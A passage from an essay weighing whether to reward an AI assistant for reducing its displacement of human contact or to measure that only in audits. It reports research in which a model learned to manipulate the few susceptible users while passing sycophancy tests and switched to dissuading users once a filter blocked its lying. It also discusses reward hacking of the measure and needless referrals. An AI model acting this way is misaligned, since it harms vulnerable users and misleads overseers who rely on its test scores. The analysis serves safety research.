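Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from cues about their character and to give harmful encouragement to them but appropriate advice to everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

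The obvious safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

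These were small models by today's standards, and real people might not rate responses as the simulated users did. But later evidence makes the worry harder to dismiss. OpenAI's failed update showed that real users' ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, and Kutasov and colleagues again found that a model can improve on a test without improving much elsewhere.

Training a model on a displacement measure is risky because the measure relies partly on users' own reports, which the model could influence. A model rewarded when users say they are content with their social lives could help them see more of their friends, but it could also persuade them that they don't need friends. Users who already depend on the assistant might be easier to persuade, and they are the people the measure is most supposed to protect.

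Diaries kept outside the chat would be harder for a model to influence than ratings inside it, especially if the model can't tell which users are taking part. A model could still change how people feel about being alone. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for rewarding longer-term results improve, and a reward based on the third month would depend on those methods.

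### Sending people away

Training could also make the opposite mistake and produce an assistant that keeps telling people to ask someone else. Suppose a user wants a table converted to another format. One response converts it and scores 2.0. Another converts it but adds that a colleague might enjoy helping next time, and scores 1.4. If such suggestions coincided with more conversations in earlier experiments, the prediction might wrongly give the second response a $v$ of +0.7 and the first a $v$ of zero. With $\lambda$ at 1, the response with the pointless suggestion would then win by 2.1 to 2.0.

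This would annoy most people and could hurt some. Someone may ask an assistant about a rash because they are embarrassed to ask anyone else, and if the assistant sends them to a friend, they may ask nobody. Anthropic's constitution says that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. Referrals also take up other people's time, so a model that sends every small question to a colleague could make work worse for that colleague.

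The company could partly solve this by limiting how much the later outcome can change the reward. If it capped $\lambda v$ at 0.25 in either direction, the table conversion would win by 2.0 to 1.65. The shorter script would still beat the complete one, by 1.9 to 1.75, because people liked the two almost equally. A cap lets predictions decide close cases without overruling a clear preference. But it can't correct wrong predictions in close cases, and there may be millions of those cases.

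### An audit or a reward?

The alternative is to keep displacement out of the reward and measure it only for audits. The company would run regular trials, publish what its assistant replaces, and let people decide whether to change the guidelines or the product. The main argument is that a measure stops being an independent check once the model trains on it. If the index improved after training, the company wouldn't know whether users' lives had improved or the model had learned to produce the right early signals.

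An audit also leaves the value judgments open to debate, because anyone can read and criticize a written principle that Claude should care about a user's other sources of support. The same judgment is much harder to criticize when it is expressed as a weight of 0.5 on a prediction inside a reward, and users who would object to it as paternalistic might never learn that it was there.

Supporters of including displacement in the reward can reply that training isn't neutral without it. If user ratings and return visits already favour answers that replace other people, setting $\lambda$ to zero lets that continue. An audit may also come too late, since a three-month trial can end after the company has replaced the model. Even a timely audit helps only if the company acts on the findings, and OpenAI released an update despite a warning from its expert testers in April 2025.

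They can also argue that audits create some of the same pressure. Suppose a company tests 20 versions that displace the same amount of conversation, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 minute a day. The top-scoring version will look about 1.9 minutes better than average by luck alone. If the company releases that version, it is optimizing for the measure, though more slowly than training would. This is a good reason to repeat the trial on the chosen version with new participants, but a weaker reason to use the measure in training, where the model has far more opportunities to exploit the measure's errors.

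I think the case for an audit is stronger for now. No company has published a surrogate index for displacement, and there isn't yet a diversion ratio for an AI assistant to base one on. Companies can already use trial results to revise their principles, choose test conversations and delay releases, and mistakes in those uses are easier to notice and undo.

The reply about neutrality implies that a company should check the rewards it already uses. It could train two versions of a model, one with the reward from user ratings and one without, and randomly assign users to them for three months. If the version trained on ratings displaced a larger number of welcome conversations, the company could reduce the weight on ratings without rewarding the model for anything new.

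If an index correctly predicted the results of several new trials, it would be easier to justify adding a small, capped term for later outcomes to the training objective. At least one of those trials would have to test a model trained on the index, because the index may predict outcomes well for ordinary models but fail for one that has learned to raise it. The company should also keep at least one measure, such as the diaries, out of training.
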